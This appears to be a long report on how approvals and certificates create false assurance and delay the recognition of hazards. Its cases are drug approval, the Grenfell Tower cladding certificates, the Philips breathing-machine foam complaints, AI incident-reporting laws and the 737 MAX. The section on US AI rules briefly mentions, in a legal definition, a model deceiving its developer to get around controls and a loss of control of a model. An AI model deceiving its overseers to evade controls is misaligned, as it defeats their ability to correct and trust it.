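People who overrate a review discount the warnings that come after it. If nobody tested for a hazard, a single warning should be enough to make that hazard more likely than not. Someone who believes the review catches 99% of hazards needs three warnings to reach the same view. If the warnings arrive a year apart, she recognizes the hazard two years later than she should.

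The calculation assumes that the warnings are independent, but ten reports prompted by one newspaper article would not be. It also leaves out the possibility that people who trust an approval may not report what they see, which could lengthen the delay.

### What patients think drug approval means

There is good evidence that many people overrate drug approval. In 2011, the physicians Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin published a national survey and randomised trial of 2,944 US adults. In the survey, 39% wrongly believed that the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% that it approves only drugs without serious side effects.

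In the trial, participants made two hypothetical choices. One was between a cholesterol drug known to reduce heart attacks and another known only to lower cholesterol. The other was between a newly approved heartburn drug and one with a longer record. Some participants first read a short explanation of what approval leaves uncertain. Of these, 71% chose the drug that reduced heart attacks, compared with 59% of those who read no explanation. For the heartburn drugs, 53% chose the older one, compared with 34%. Explanations that only gave the facts worked about as well as those that also advised people what to choose.

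A few sentences can therefore partly correct the mistake. But choosing between imaginary drugs is easier than questioning a prescription from one's own doctor, and the trial did not measure whether people who overrate approval are slower to recognise a side effect.

Cancer patients still differ in what they think approval means. In *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty*, a 2026 study, almost all participants knew that the FDA approves new cancer drugs, but few knew that it can do so by different routes. Many took approval to mean that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, which is close to the FDA's standard. Others assumed that an approved drug "helps most people" or is better than the standard treatment, though a drug can be approved without meeting either description.

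Official information does little to correct these beliefs. *Communication of anticancer drug benefits and related uncertainties to patients and clinicians* examines the regulated documents that accompany new cancer drugs in Europe. Patients cannot use them to tell drugs with a clinically meaningful benefit from drugs whose effects remain very uncertain, because the documents don't mention gaps in the evidence. Regulators know about many of these gaps when they approve a drug, so it would take them little effort to reduce the false assurance their decisions create.

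### Safety caps and the lulling effect

Overrating a protection can also make people less careful. The economist Kip Viscusi called this the lulling effect, using the example of child-resistant caps, which US regulators required on aspirin and some other drugs from 1972. A cap is a physical safeguard rather than an approval, but parents could treat the official requirement as a reason to worry less about where they kept the bottle.

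In *The Lulling Effect* (1984), Viscusi found that the safety-cap requirement had no significant effect on the rate of aspirin poisoning, but the rate at which children swallowed other painkillers shifted upwards after 1972. He attributed both results to parents becoming less cautious in general. Some parents left the caps off because they were hard to open, and others left bottles within reach because they thought the caps were "child proof". On his account, this carelessness then spread to medicines without the caps. He repeated the argument in *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, but there he attributed the caps' failure only "in part" to parents.

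The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which oversees the packaging rules, reached a much more favourable conclusion. Its *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* estimates that child-resistant packaging for aspirin and oral prescription medicines has saved about 700 children since the early 1970s. CPSC staff allowed for the general decline in accidental deaths among children and for changes in how much of these medicines people took.

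The two findings are partly compatible, because Viscusi's abstract concerns poisonings and the CPSC counted deaths. A stiff cap might fail to keep a child out of a bottle but still limit how many tablets the child swallows. However, Viscusi inferred what parents were doing at home from national poisoning rates, which other changes in the 1970s could have affected, and the CPSC was judging a policy it was responsible for. The caps probably saved lives, and some parents may well have become less careful at the same time.

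In *False Sense of Security* (2018), the risk communication consultant Peter Sandman applies much the same idea to precautions in general, which can make people feel safer by more than they protect them. But he warns that people tend to make this accusation only against measures they already dislike. In 2014, California repealed a law requiring food workers to wear gloves, on the grounds that gloves gave them a false sense of security.

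The opposite tendency also exists, in that people who take one precaution are often more likely to take others. Someone who buys a burglar alarm, for example, may also be more careful about locking the windows. But Sandman describes a 2017 survey of health workers who had had a flu-like illness, in which 45% of those vaccinated against flu had gone to work while ill, compared with 29% of the unvaccinated. The vaccine may have made some of them overconfident. The most dedicated staff may also have been both more likely to get vaccinated and more reluctant to stay at home. The lulling effect is plausible in general, but its size has to be measured case by case.

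### Certification labels for AI

Researchers have started to test whether certificates and labels change how people treat AI systems, and their results conflict. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes one study in which labels increased users' trust in AI and another, by Wischnewski and colleagues, that found no evidence of an increase. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a paper on automated investment advisers, lists further studies that found no effect. In one from 2008, participants may not have recognised or understood the label.

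Wischnewski and colleagues explain their result with a "trust tipping point". According to this theory, a label can raise trust in a system that people consider moderately trustworthy, but adds little if they already trust it. If so, a certificate would create more false assurance around an unfamiliar medical chatbot than around one that millions of people use every day.

Research on persuasion suggests that some people treat a label as a shortcut and look no further, while others take it as a prompt to think about the system's strengths and weaknesses. The shortcut carries a greater risk of false assurance, because someone who notices only the label never learns what it covers.

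People's opinions of a system are also an imperfect guide to how much they rely on it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people and a sycophantic AI, one that tended to flatter its users or agree with them. Participants saw either no label, a notice that the system was an AI, a warning that it was sycophantic, or a warning that also described the impact of sycophancy.

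The plain notice made no detectable difference. Both warnings slightly lowered people's trust in the system and their stated likelihood of using it again. The largest effect, on moral trust, was 0.18 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen person who saw no label would give a higher rating than one who saw a warning only about 55% of the time. The warnings had little effect on how far people followed the AI's advice.

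This suggests that once people rely on a system, telling them about a flaw may change their opinion of it more than their behaviour. It is only indirect evidence about approval, because it concerns a warning rather than a certificate. A direct test of false assurance would give everyone the same faulty AI, tell half of them that it was certified, and measure how long each group took to notice the fault.

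A mistaken approval may do less damage when people can see the mistake. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels that mark images as AI-generated, found that users' trust in the labels was fragile when some were wrong. Users can sometimes see that an image has the wrong label, but nobody can tell how a wall panel will burn by looking at it.

### Grenfell Tower: the cladding certificate

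On 14 June 2017 a fire spread up and around the outside walls of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. A public inquiry published its final report in September 2024. The part on building products, *The testing and marketing of key products* (Grenfell Tower Inquiry, 2024), records in unusual detail how a misleading certificate came about.

The flames spread so fast mainly because of the cladding, which contractors had added during a refurbishment. Each panel consisted of 3 mm of polyethylene, a combustible plastic, between two thin sheets of aluminium. The manufacturer, Arconic, sold the panels in Britain as Reynobond 55 PE, with a certificate from the British Board of Agrément (BBA). Heath's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 28* describes the BBA as the construction industry's "most trusted certifying body". Permission to put the panels on a building had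 to come from the local council's building control department, not the BBA, but Arconic knew that it could not sell them for British housing projects without a BBA certificate.

Builders could rivet flat panels to a frame, or have the panels folded into shallow trays, called cassettes, and hang those on rails. Grenfell had cassettes. In December 2004 a French laboratory tested both versions for Arconic. The riveted panels appeared to achieve European Class B for their reaction to fire, although an Arconic manager later wrote that the company had got this result by "arranging" the system to pass. The laboratory stopped the cassette test after 850 seconds because heat release had passed 400 kilowatts.

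When the BBA asked for fire data on the polyethylene panels in 2007, Arconic sent the test result for riveted panels and withheld the one for cassette panels. Its contract with the BBA required it to disclose all its test data. The inquiry concluded that Arconic had "deliberately and dishonestly" concealed how much the fixing method mattered.

The BBA made serious mistakes of its own. The laboratory stated in its report on the riveted panels that the result applied only to that version, yet the BBA issued a certificate for both versions without distinguishing between them. It also asked an outside fire expert for advice about the back of the panel, then told her it no longer needed any and accepted a test on a solid aluminium sheet instead. Arconic's manager reviewed the draft certificate at least three times, and the BBA accepted his proposed wording each time.

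The BBA wrote on the first page of its January 2008 certificate that the panels "may be regarded as having a Class 0 surface". Class 0 was a British fire rating that official guidance accepted for the outer walls of buildings over 18 metres tall. Arconic had given the BBA evidence that a fire-retardant version of the panel met this rating, but none for the ordinary polyethylene version. A BBA manager told the inquiry that the phrase was not intended to mean that the panels had achieved Class 0, and that someone who read the whole document would have understood this. He accepted that the wording was "poor", and the inquiry called it misleading.

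A careful reader of the certificate could have found some of the problems. The BBA had recorded that the Class 0 tests used a fire-retardant sample, and had warned that other colours might perform differently. Smoke Silver, the colour used on Grenfell, was not one of the colours tested. But careful reading would not have revealed the failed cassette test. The inquiry thought that any reasonably competent professional should have read the certificate in full, and that Arconic and the BBA were both responsible for the misleading statement about Class 0.

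### Grenfell Tower: who relied on the certificate

In April 2014 Arconic sent the certificate to Harley Facades, the cladding subcontractor, which passed it to the main contractor, Rydon, and the architects, Studio E. According to Inside Housing's *Grenfell cladding contractor "took it on trust" that products complied, inquiry hears*, Harley's founder, Ray Bailey, relied on the manufacturers for compliance and was "confused" by basic fire standards. Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry recap* reports that the architect Bruce Sounes testified he thought building control was mainly responsible for confirming that the design met the regulations.

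Inside Housing's *Grenfell building control inspector fell below the standards of a competent surveyor* reports that John Hoban, the council's building control surveyor, admitted he may have "just looked at the first page" of the cladding certificate, which contained the statement about Class 0.

The insulation behind the panels had a similar history. Its maker, Celotex, obtained a certificate from Local Authority Building Control (LABC), which represents council building control teams. Jonathan Roper, a Celotex witness, said he had helped manipulate a fire test by adding fire-resisting boards to the rig. Inside Housing's *Grenfell insulation firm intentionally dishonestly secured certificate* reports that he also accepted that putting the claim about tall buildings into an official-looking certificate was "intentional, deliberate and dishonest". Celotex gave this certificate to Harley, and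 Hoban had also seen it.

On paper, the project therefore had several layers of checking, but most depended on the same certificates. In the worked example above, two independent reviews that each catch 70% of hazards would reduce the chance of a hazard from 10% to about 1.1%. If the second reviewer simply accepts the first one's verdict, the chance stays at 3.4%. If the first reviewer never tested for the hazard, it stays at 10% however many people sign the file afterwards. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* concluded that building control approval should have exposed any errors in the choice of materials before work began.

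At Grenfell, people whose job included checking the materials said they had trusted the certificates instead. Most cases lack such direct evidence of false assurance. Harley Facades' *Module 1 Opening submissions* call the firm's confidence in the certification "badly misplaced" and add that nobody on the project ever raised a concern about the materials.

These witnesses had good reason to shift blame onto the BBA and the manufacturers, so their accounts need some caution. A contractor who was confused about fire standards might have missed the danger even without a certificate, and a surveyor who reads only the first page may not have read a test report either. But by September 2007 many people in the construction industry were already seriously worried about panels with polyethylene cores. That month a consultant asked an audience that included Arconic's marketing manager who would be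 responsible if a building clad in them caught fire and killed 60 or 70 people. Without a certificate, Harley or the council would have had to ask Arconic for test results on the panels they were actually buying, and the certificate gave them an excuse not to.

### Reform since the Grenfell fire

The inquiry recommended that a single construction regulator certify products itself, that every certificate include copies of the supporting test results, and that manufacturers give the regulator the full testing history of each product. The UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026) lists all of these as accepted in principle and still in progress. The government will not let the new regulator issue certificates, because it thinks this would create a conflict of interest. It plans to license private certifiers instead, and to develop public testing facilities, according to Inside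 Housing's *Government unveils reforms of construction product regime*.

The full testing history would have mattered most at Grenfell. The government wants people who choose products to have free access to the test results "relied on" when a product goes on sale. That rule alone would not have exposed Arconic's failed cassette test, because Arconic did not rely on it. The government also wants the regulator to have the power to demand any testing information it considers necessary, which could have exposed the test if an official had thought to ask. Arconic already had a contractual duty to disclose its tests and ignored it, so much of the effect of these proposals will depend on inspections and penalties.

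The changes are slow. *Construction products reform white paper published*, by the law firm Gowling WLG, gives late 2027 as the target for a general safety requirement for construction products to take effect. New offences and the single regulator need an act of Parliament, which has no fixed date. By September 2026 the UK government had completed 30 of the inquiry's 61 outstanding recommendations, and it expects to finish the rest by the end of 2029.

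Much of the dangerous cladding is still in place. At the end of July 2026, the government was monitoring 4,697 residential buildings over 11 metres tall with unsafe cladding. Contractors had finished work on 1,833 and had not started on 2,146. In November, a committee of MPs was considering a bill to speed up the work (Apps, 2026, *Will the government's new remediation bill actually work?*).

No court has yet decided whether anyone committed a crime. In September 2026 police asked prosecutors to consider charges including corporate manslaughter and gross negligence manslaughter, according to Reuters' *UK police ask prosecutors to consider manslaughter charges over Grenfell fire* (2026). The files cover 20 companies and 54 people. Hits Radio's *Grenfell fire investigators pass files on 20 firms and 54 people* reports that prosecutors will decide on charges before the fire's tenth anniversary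 in June 2027.

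## Monitoring after approval, and how early reports are lost

Once an approved product is in use, regulators monitor it by collecting and studying reports, health data and trials. A harm that one method misses may be obvious with another.

### Where the evidence comes from

The simplest source of evidence after approval is a voluntary report, in which a doctor or patient tells the regulator about an injury that a product may have caused. Anyone can send one, so these reports can reveal reactions too rare for any trial to detect. But somebody first has to suspect the product. A doctor will ask what a previously healthy 30-year-old with liver failure has been taking, but may attribute a 75-year-old smoker's heart attack to age and smoking. A drug that causes heart attacks can therefore escape suspicion for years.

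Makers often have a legal duty to report problems. In the United States, a device company has 30 days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury that its product may have caused. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. In principle, the agency therefore learns of a fault before anyone is hurt, but the company decides whether a complaint describes such a malfunction.

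Health records and insurance claims include people who never filed a report. Researchers can use them to compare illness among users and non-users, which is often the best way to detect a rise in a common disease. But the records leave out a lot. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, describes a Canadian study of cancer among users of sleep machines that had no information on whether patients used their machines regularly. Counting patients who don't use their machines as users makes any harm look smaller than it is.

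A registry lists the people who received a product, such as an artificial hip, and follows them for years. It can show that one model wears out sooner than another, but it covers only the outcomes its designers chose to record.

Regulators can also require a company to run another trial after approval. Because patients are assigned at random, a trial gives the strongest evidence of whether the product or the illness it treats caused a harm. But these trials take years and, like those before approval, are usually too small to detect a rare reaction. Recruiting is also hard because patients can get the product without joining.

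### The proportional reporting ratio

The FDA receives 2 to 4 million reports a year about medical devices alone, according to GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025). Analysts search such reports for signals, which are patterns that suggest but don't prove that a product causes a harm. One common tool is the proportional reporting ratio, which compares the share of a product's reports that mention an event with the share for all other products.

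Suppose a database holds 200 reports about a drug, and 20 of them mention liver failure. It also holds 100,000 reports about all other drugs, and 1,000 of those mention liver failure. The ratio is:

(20 ÷ 200) ÷ (1,000 ÷ 100,000) = 10% ÷ 1% = 10

If reports about this drug followed the general pattern, about two would mention liver failure. Twenty is a good reason to investigate.

A ratio of 10 does not mean that people who take the drug are ten times as likely to have liver failure, because the calculation never uses the number of people who took it. The 20 reports could come from 10,000 patients or from 10 million, and the ratio would still be 10. A drug that causes few other complaints will also have a higher ratio, because liver failure makes up a larger share of its reports.

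Under-reporting distorts the ratio only when it is uneven. If half the reports of every kind went missing, the ratio would still be 10. But suppose doctors believe this drug is safe for the liver and send in only a quarter of the liver reports they otherwise would. The database then holds five liver reports out of 185 for the drug, and the ratio falls to 2.7. Misplaced confidence in a drug can therefore weaken the signal that would have shown doctors they were wrong.

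Publicity can raise or lower the ratio. If a television programme about liver failure prompts 80 more reports of it, the ratio rises to about 36, although the drug is no more dangerous than before. If the programme is instead about nausea and prompts 1,800 reports of nausea, liver failure makes up only 20 of 2,000 reports and the ratio falls to 1, so the signal disappears.

The FDA's *Problems Reported with Recalled Philips Ventilators, BiPAP Machines, and CPAP Machines* (2024) also notes that device reports usually cannot show on their own how common an event is or what caused it, because events are under-reported and the reports can contain errors or lack details about use.

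### How approval can weaken the search

A company has to finish the studies needed for approval before it can earn any money from a product. Once the product is on sale, another study may reveal something that reduces sales. Follow-up studies can therefore become less urgent to the company, as has happened with trials that the FDA required after accelerated drug approvals.

Regulators' own monitoring projects can stall too. In 2016 the FDA gave a non-profit organisation $3 million to start an early-warning system for devices, based on health records, insurance claims and registries. ProPublica reported in 2023 that the full system still did not exist. The organisation, whose members include device makers, said it would need as much as $50 million a year.

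Many complaints reach the maker first, and it has a reason to interpret them in its product's favor. ProPublica and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette found that in 2022 companies filed one in eight device reports, more than 232,000 in all, after the 30-day deadline. Becton Dickinson held back 25,000 reports about faulty infusion pumps, some dating from 2010, until it recalled the pumps nine years later. The company said none of them involved an injury or death.

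Late filing can also be hard to detect afterwards. When companies updated a report, the FDA told them to replace the date on which they had first learned of the problem. The newspapers found changed dates on one in five reports, out of more than 100,000 from large device makers. The agency keeps the earlier versions, but not in its public database, so a doctor searching there could mistake an old problem for a new one.

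Confidence in a product also affects how people explain an accident. Someone who is almost certain that a machine works will usually blame the operator, as some people blamed the pilots after the first 737 MAX crash. For a single accident, this may well be the best guess. But if ten hospitals each record one accident as a training problem, nobody sees that all ten involved the same type of machine.

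Companies would have reasons to hide complaints even if no regulator had approved their products. Approval makes the problem worse to the extent that it leads doctors, patients and officials to ask fewer questions.

### Philips breathing machines: the complaints

Philips Respironics, a subsidiary of Royal Philips, made ventilators, which help patients breathe or breathe for them, and CPAP and BiPAP machines, which blow air through a mask to keep a sleeper's airway open. The FDA had cleared the machines. From 2008, Philips used a polyester-based polyurethane foam to quiet them. Heat and humidity can make this foam crumble, and patients breathe the air that passes through the machine.

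In June 2010 Philips found foam particles in a machine that a customer had returned. ProPublica reports that the company did not disclose this complaint for the next decade, and that it had received more than 500 reports of contamination or related problems by the end of 2014. In 2015 another Philips subsidiary received complaints about crumbling foam in ventilators in Japan and arranged repairs there.

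According to FDA inspectors who visited Philips Respironics after the recall, the company learned of the overseas repairs by November 2015 but did not document an investigation of its own. Tests in 2016 showed that this type of foam held up poorly in heat and humidity combined. In April 2018 Philips opened a preliminary inquiry into its Trilogy ventilators. The company counted 17 cases, rated harm as unlikely and closed the inquiry after ten weeks. It left out the CPAP and BiPAP machines, although many contained the same foam. That August it decided to keep the foam in the Trilogy design.

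By the time Philips opened a formal investigation in June 2019, a laboratory had found that DreamStation, its popular CPAP machine, gave off more formaldehyde than the tolerable limit. A company assessment from December 2020 concluded that the degraded foam in its machines posed "a significant biological risk" and might cause cancer. Meanwhile, Philips was making more ventilators with the same foam for the COVID-19 pandemic.

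Philips disclosed the problem in a report to shareholders on 26 April 2021, according to *Veterans Health Administration response to 2021 recall of Philips Respironics devices*. The company told the FDA the same month. Its chief executive assured investors that, to the best of the company's knowledge, people could safely keep using the machines. On 14 June Philips announced a recall that eventually covered as many as 15 million devices.

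There are several counts of the early complaints, and they differ enormously.

| Count | Number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Philips' 2018 inquiry | 17 | Cases of degraded foam in Trilogy ventilators |
| Reports that the FDA received, 2011 to April 2021 | 30 | Reports that Philips linked to foam breakdown |
| Philips' April 2021 analysis | 1,254 | Complaints since 2014 that it confirmed as related to foam degradation |
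| ProPublica's first analysis | More than 3,700 | Complaints that Philips withheld from the FDA over 11 years |
| FDA inspectors' search | More than 222,000 | Complaints since 2008 containing words such as "foam", "debris" or "black" |

The largest figure is the least useful because a complaint containing the word "black" may have nothing to do with foam. Citeline's *'A Very Broad Search'* (2021) reported that Philips' chief executive said the inspector had wildly overcounted. But even the total Philips confirmed is about 40 times the number of foam reports that had reached the FDA. ProPublica later obtained records of another 1,100 complaints that Philips had not passed on before the recall.

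Even reports in the FDA's database were easy to miss. In early 2021 Philips searched the database for foam problems in Trilogy ventilators and found three reports, although at least 14 of the 17 cases from the company's own 2018 inquiry had reports on file with the agency.

### What the FDA knew, and whether the foam did harm

The FDA says it acted as soon as it learned of the safety concerns in April 2021. But the newspapers found that it had received hundreds of complaints from Philips about the machines over the previous decade, including one in 2011 about a "black substance in the air path" of a ventilator. None led to a public alert, and the FDA answered that it reads all complaints, that the debris could have come from outside the machines, and that the reports specifically about foam did not mention injured patients. In 2014 the agency had co-hosted a meeting where participants discussed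 how materials inside ventilators could contaminate patients' air.

Reports rose sharply after April 2021, and by the end of September 2023 the FDA had received more than 116,000, of which 561 mentioned a death. Part of the increase was older complaints that Philips submitted late, and much of the rest probably came from users who had heard about the recall. Philips (2023) calculated that 93% of the first 99,000 or so reports alleged a technical malfunction without serious injury. The 30 early reports made the problem look far too small, but the later reports that mention a death don't establish that the machines caused it.

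Philips says it had few foam complaints before the recall, judged each one individually, and recognised the problem's possible significance only in early 2021. It says it filed the late reports "out of an abundance of caution". The company also pointed out that some customers had cleaned their machines with ozone, which it said made the foam break down faster. The FDA replied that the machines themselves posed an unreasonable risk. Ozone may well have contributed, but Philips' tests in 2016 had found that heat and humidity could damage the foam.

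How much harm the foam did remains uncertain. In December 2021 Philips announced test results that it considered reassuring. The FDA rejected that conclusion in emails to the company in 2022 but, apart from a passage deep in a technical letter, did not make its objections public until October 2023. Philips (2026) states that the extra tests the FDA asked for have confirmed that its sleep machines are unlikely to cause "appreciable harm", and cites 13 independent epidemiological studies that found no link with cancer. Tests on the ventilators continue.

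Some laboratory tests did find that the foam could damage cells' genetic material. Valdes Bracamontes and Dubey (2025), in *There Was Something in the Air*, describe a patient whose lung disease cleared up after he stopped using one of the machines. A single case can't establish a cause, and the paper notes that researchers have hardly studied illnesses other than cancer. The evidence so far counts against a large increase in cancer, but the risks of lung disease and the risks to patients on ventilators are much less certain.

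The case is therefore clearer evidence that a defect was hidden than that widespread harm was, and it is only weak evidence of false assurance. Philips held most of the complaints, so much of the delay would have happened whatever anyone thought of FDA clearance. Some users washed black particles out of their equipment and kept using it, which could have been because they trusted a cleared device or because they had received no warning. FDA staff may have been quick to assume that the dirt came from outside. Trust in the clearance could explain that too, but so could the sheer number of reports.

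In 2024 Philips agreed to a court order that restricts American production and sales of new machines until the company meets a list of requirements (FDA, *Federal Court Enters Consent Decree Against Philips Respironics*).

### Who starts a device recall

American device regulation normally depends on the manufacturer. GAO counted 3,934 device recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Manufacturers identified the problem in 3,788 of them (96%) and the FDA in 145, and the FDA formally requested the remaining recall. The agency has had the power to order recalls since 1990 but has used it four times, and not since 1992.

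The 96% figure is partly good news, since the company that receives the complaints should be the first to find the problem. But it doesn't measure how long the company took. The Philips recall was voluntary and happened during these years.

A company that starts a recall also plans how to carry it out. FDA officials told GAO that they can recommend changes to the plan but cannot legally require them. They also said they often lack the staff to read companies' progress reports or to check in person whether customers were told about the recall. The agency began hiring three more recall staff and contracted for a fourth person, but a federal hiring freeze in early 2025 prevented it from filling the posts, and the contract was cancelled.

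### Reporting rules for AI incidents

Governments have begun to write similar reporting duties for AI. The broadest, in Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, applies to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes many AI systems used in hiring, education and biometric identification. Reports go to national authorities, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*.

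The European Commission originally expected this duty to start in August 2026. In July the EU published amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 depends on the high-risk category, so it probably has little practical effect before those dates. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments also make the EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, the sole supervisor of systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and the office will receive some incident reports directly.

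A separate EU duty is already in force for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 has also applied since January 2026 to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a faster federal duty, but it had not become law by early December 2026. The table describes the bill's July text, which its sponsors have since revised.

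| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Main high-risk rules postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Providers to national authorities or, for some systems, the AI Office | 2 days for widespread violations or critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | In force since August 2025 | Developers to the AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
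| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Frontier developers to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is imminent danger to life |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bill | Frontier developers to the Commerce Department | 72 hours, or 24 hours to law enforcement if there is imminent danger to life |

The EU's fairly broad definition of a serious incident includes a single death, serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. But the harm must have happened, so a near miss does not count. American device makers have to report some malfunctions that hurt nobody.

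The American AI rules are aimed at catastrophes and use the term "critical safety incident". In both SB 53 and the July bill, the term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Under SB 53, stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or loss of control of a model count only if someone is injured or killed. The July bill drops that condition, so officials would hear of such events earlier.

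Neither definition covers harms that happen to one person at a time. If a chatbot gave bad medical advice that killed 1,000 people in separate conversations, no single incident would come near the threshold of 50. OxyContin's harm also came through many separate deaths, and regulators usually discover such a pattern through reports of individual cases. Developers would also be the first to judge whether a model's deception had materially increased the risk, much as Philips decided which complaints to pass on.

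The FRONTIER Act would also let members of the public report critical safety incidents confidentially, which could bring in warnings that a developer had missed or held back. The responsible official would have to review every report from a developer, but would not have to review those from the public.

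## Why regulators are slow to reverse an approval

A regulator may leave an approval in place even after it receives warnings. A regulator that is reluctant to reverse an approval requires less proof of safety to keep it than to grant it. Before approval, the company has to show that its product is acceptably safe, but afterwards critics often have to show that it is dangerous, so the product stays on sale if nobody has shown either.

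Suppose an agency refuses any new product with more than a 1% chance of a serious hidden hazard, but removes an approved one only when that chance exceeds 50%. An approved product found to have a 20% chance would stay on the market, even though the agency would have refused it as a new product. Some gap between the two thresholds is reasonable, because people already depend on the approved product and may suffer if they lose it. The agency is too reluctant when the gap is wider than those losses justify.

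### Proposed causes

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that the agency's power depends on how doctors, companies, politicians and other audiences regard it. Withdrawing a drug suggests to them that the agency was wrong to approve it. Carpenter's evidence is mostly historical. Concern for reputation can also favour withdrawal, because once a danger is widely reported, an agency may lose more respect by keeping the product on the market than by removing it.

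People may also become committed to their own past decisions, regardless of what others think. In a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw, business students chose which division of a company to fund and then learned that it had done badly. They then gave it more money than did students who had taken over after someone else's bad choice. The participants were not regulators, and many people contribute to an agency's decisions. But if this explanation is right, officials who had no part in an approval should find it easier to reverse.

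A related explanation is that when the same office approves a product and monitors it, its staff have to look for evidence against their own work. David Graham, an FDA drug safety scientist, made this argument about Vioxx. In aviation, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* describes gaps in how the FAA understood and supervised Boeing's work. HSToday reported that engineers in the FAA's Boeing office had trouble balancing certification with oversight. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), written by Democratic staff, that office had 25 engineers and technical project managers to oversee about 1,500 Boeing engineers acting on the FAA's behalf. An office that small might miss a danger even if its staff were not defensive about their earlier decisions.

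Officials often cite the law as a reason for the delay. A company has to prove its case to get an approval, but an agency that wants to withdraw one usually has to give reasons, offer the company a hearing and be ready to defend the decision in court. Officials may therefore wait for evidence that would survive a legal challenge, even if they already think the product is too risky.

Regulators also worry about disrupting supply. The FDA considers shortages when it decides what to do about a defective drug, and patients who need a ventilator can't go without one. Avoiding a shortage can be a good reason to delay rather than a bias. It should matter least when a safe substitute is readily available, so long delays in those cases need another explanation.

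### The 737 MAX after the first crash

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA had certified the model in March 2017.

Suspicion soon fell on MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It acted when a single sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, and on the Lion Air flight that sensor gave a false reading. The software activated more than 20 times while the pilots fought it. Most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS, because the FAA had agreed in 2016 to let Boeing leave it out of the flight manual.

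The fullest account of what followed is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it and harshly criticized both Boeing and the FAA. The documents and interviews they quote are stronger evidence than their conclusions about motive. The committee's senior Republicans were milder, saying in AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737* that the FAA had followed its certification process but had relied on assumptions that it and Boeing now needed to re-examine.

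On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a binding order to the aircraft's operators. The agency warned that a false reading from one sensor could cause repeated nose-down commands and "possible impact with terrain". It told pilots to follow the existing checklist for a runaway stabiliser, which is uncommanded movement of the tail surface that helps control the aircraft's pitch.

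FAA staff had named MCAS in a draft of the directive, but the agency removed the reference. Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA in August 2019, later said this was because the role of MCAS in the crash was still unclear and because a name that appeared nowhere in the pilots' manuals might confuse them in an emergency. The FAA wanted crews to recognise the runaway stabiliser instead of trying to diagnose MCAS.

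Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, disagreed. She told the committee that the directive left pilots with a poor understanding of MCAS and did not require training on it. The warning signs also differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser, which made the problem harder to diagnose.

The FAA had a point about emergencies, because a pilot with a few seconds to act needs an instruction more than an explanation. But pilots could have learned about MCAS on the ground. The name was unfamiliar only because the FAA had approved removing MCAS from the manual, so one questionable decision became the reason for another. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many had asked for information.

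### The FAA's risk calculation

On 3 December 2018 the FAA completed an estimate of how many more crashes MCAS would cause if Boeing did not fix it. It used the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) explains that the agency uses such calculations to decide whether an aircraft is unsafe and what to do about it.

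The main inputs and results were as follows.

- **Exposure:** The FAA assumed that 4,800 MAX aircraft would eventually fly, over a fleet life of about 30 years.
- **Pilots:** It assumed that one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly when MCAS activated by mistake. Polek (2019), in *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes*, reported that the other 99 would have to follow the directive and react within 10 seconds, despite a barrage of alarms.
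- **Deaths:** It assumed that a crash would kill everyone on board, plus five people on the ground for every 100 in the aircraft.
- **Result:** It predicted 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

These figures imply about 181 people on each aircraft. If only the crew's response could prevent a malfunction from causing a crash, they also imply about 1,540 malfunctions over the life of the fleet. The predicted number of crashes was 770 times the 0.02 threshold at which the FAA must at least issue a directive. But the agency had already issued one, and the procedure did not require it to ground the fleet.

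The FAA let the MAX keep flying because it expected Boeing to fix the software by July 2019. In late November a Boeing official had told American Airlines pilots that the fix might take about six weeks. By the time of the second crash, Boeing was aiming for 12 April, according to Insurance Journal (2020).

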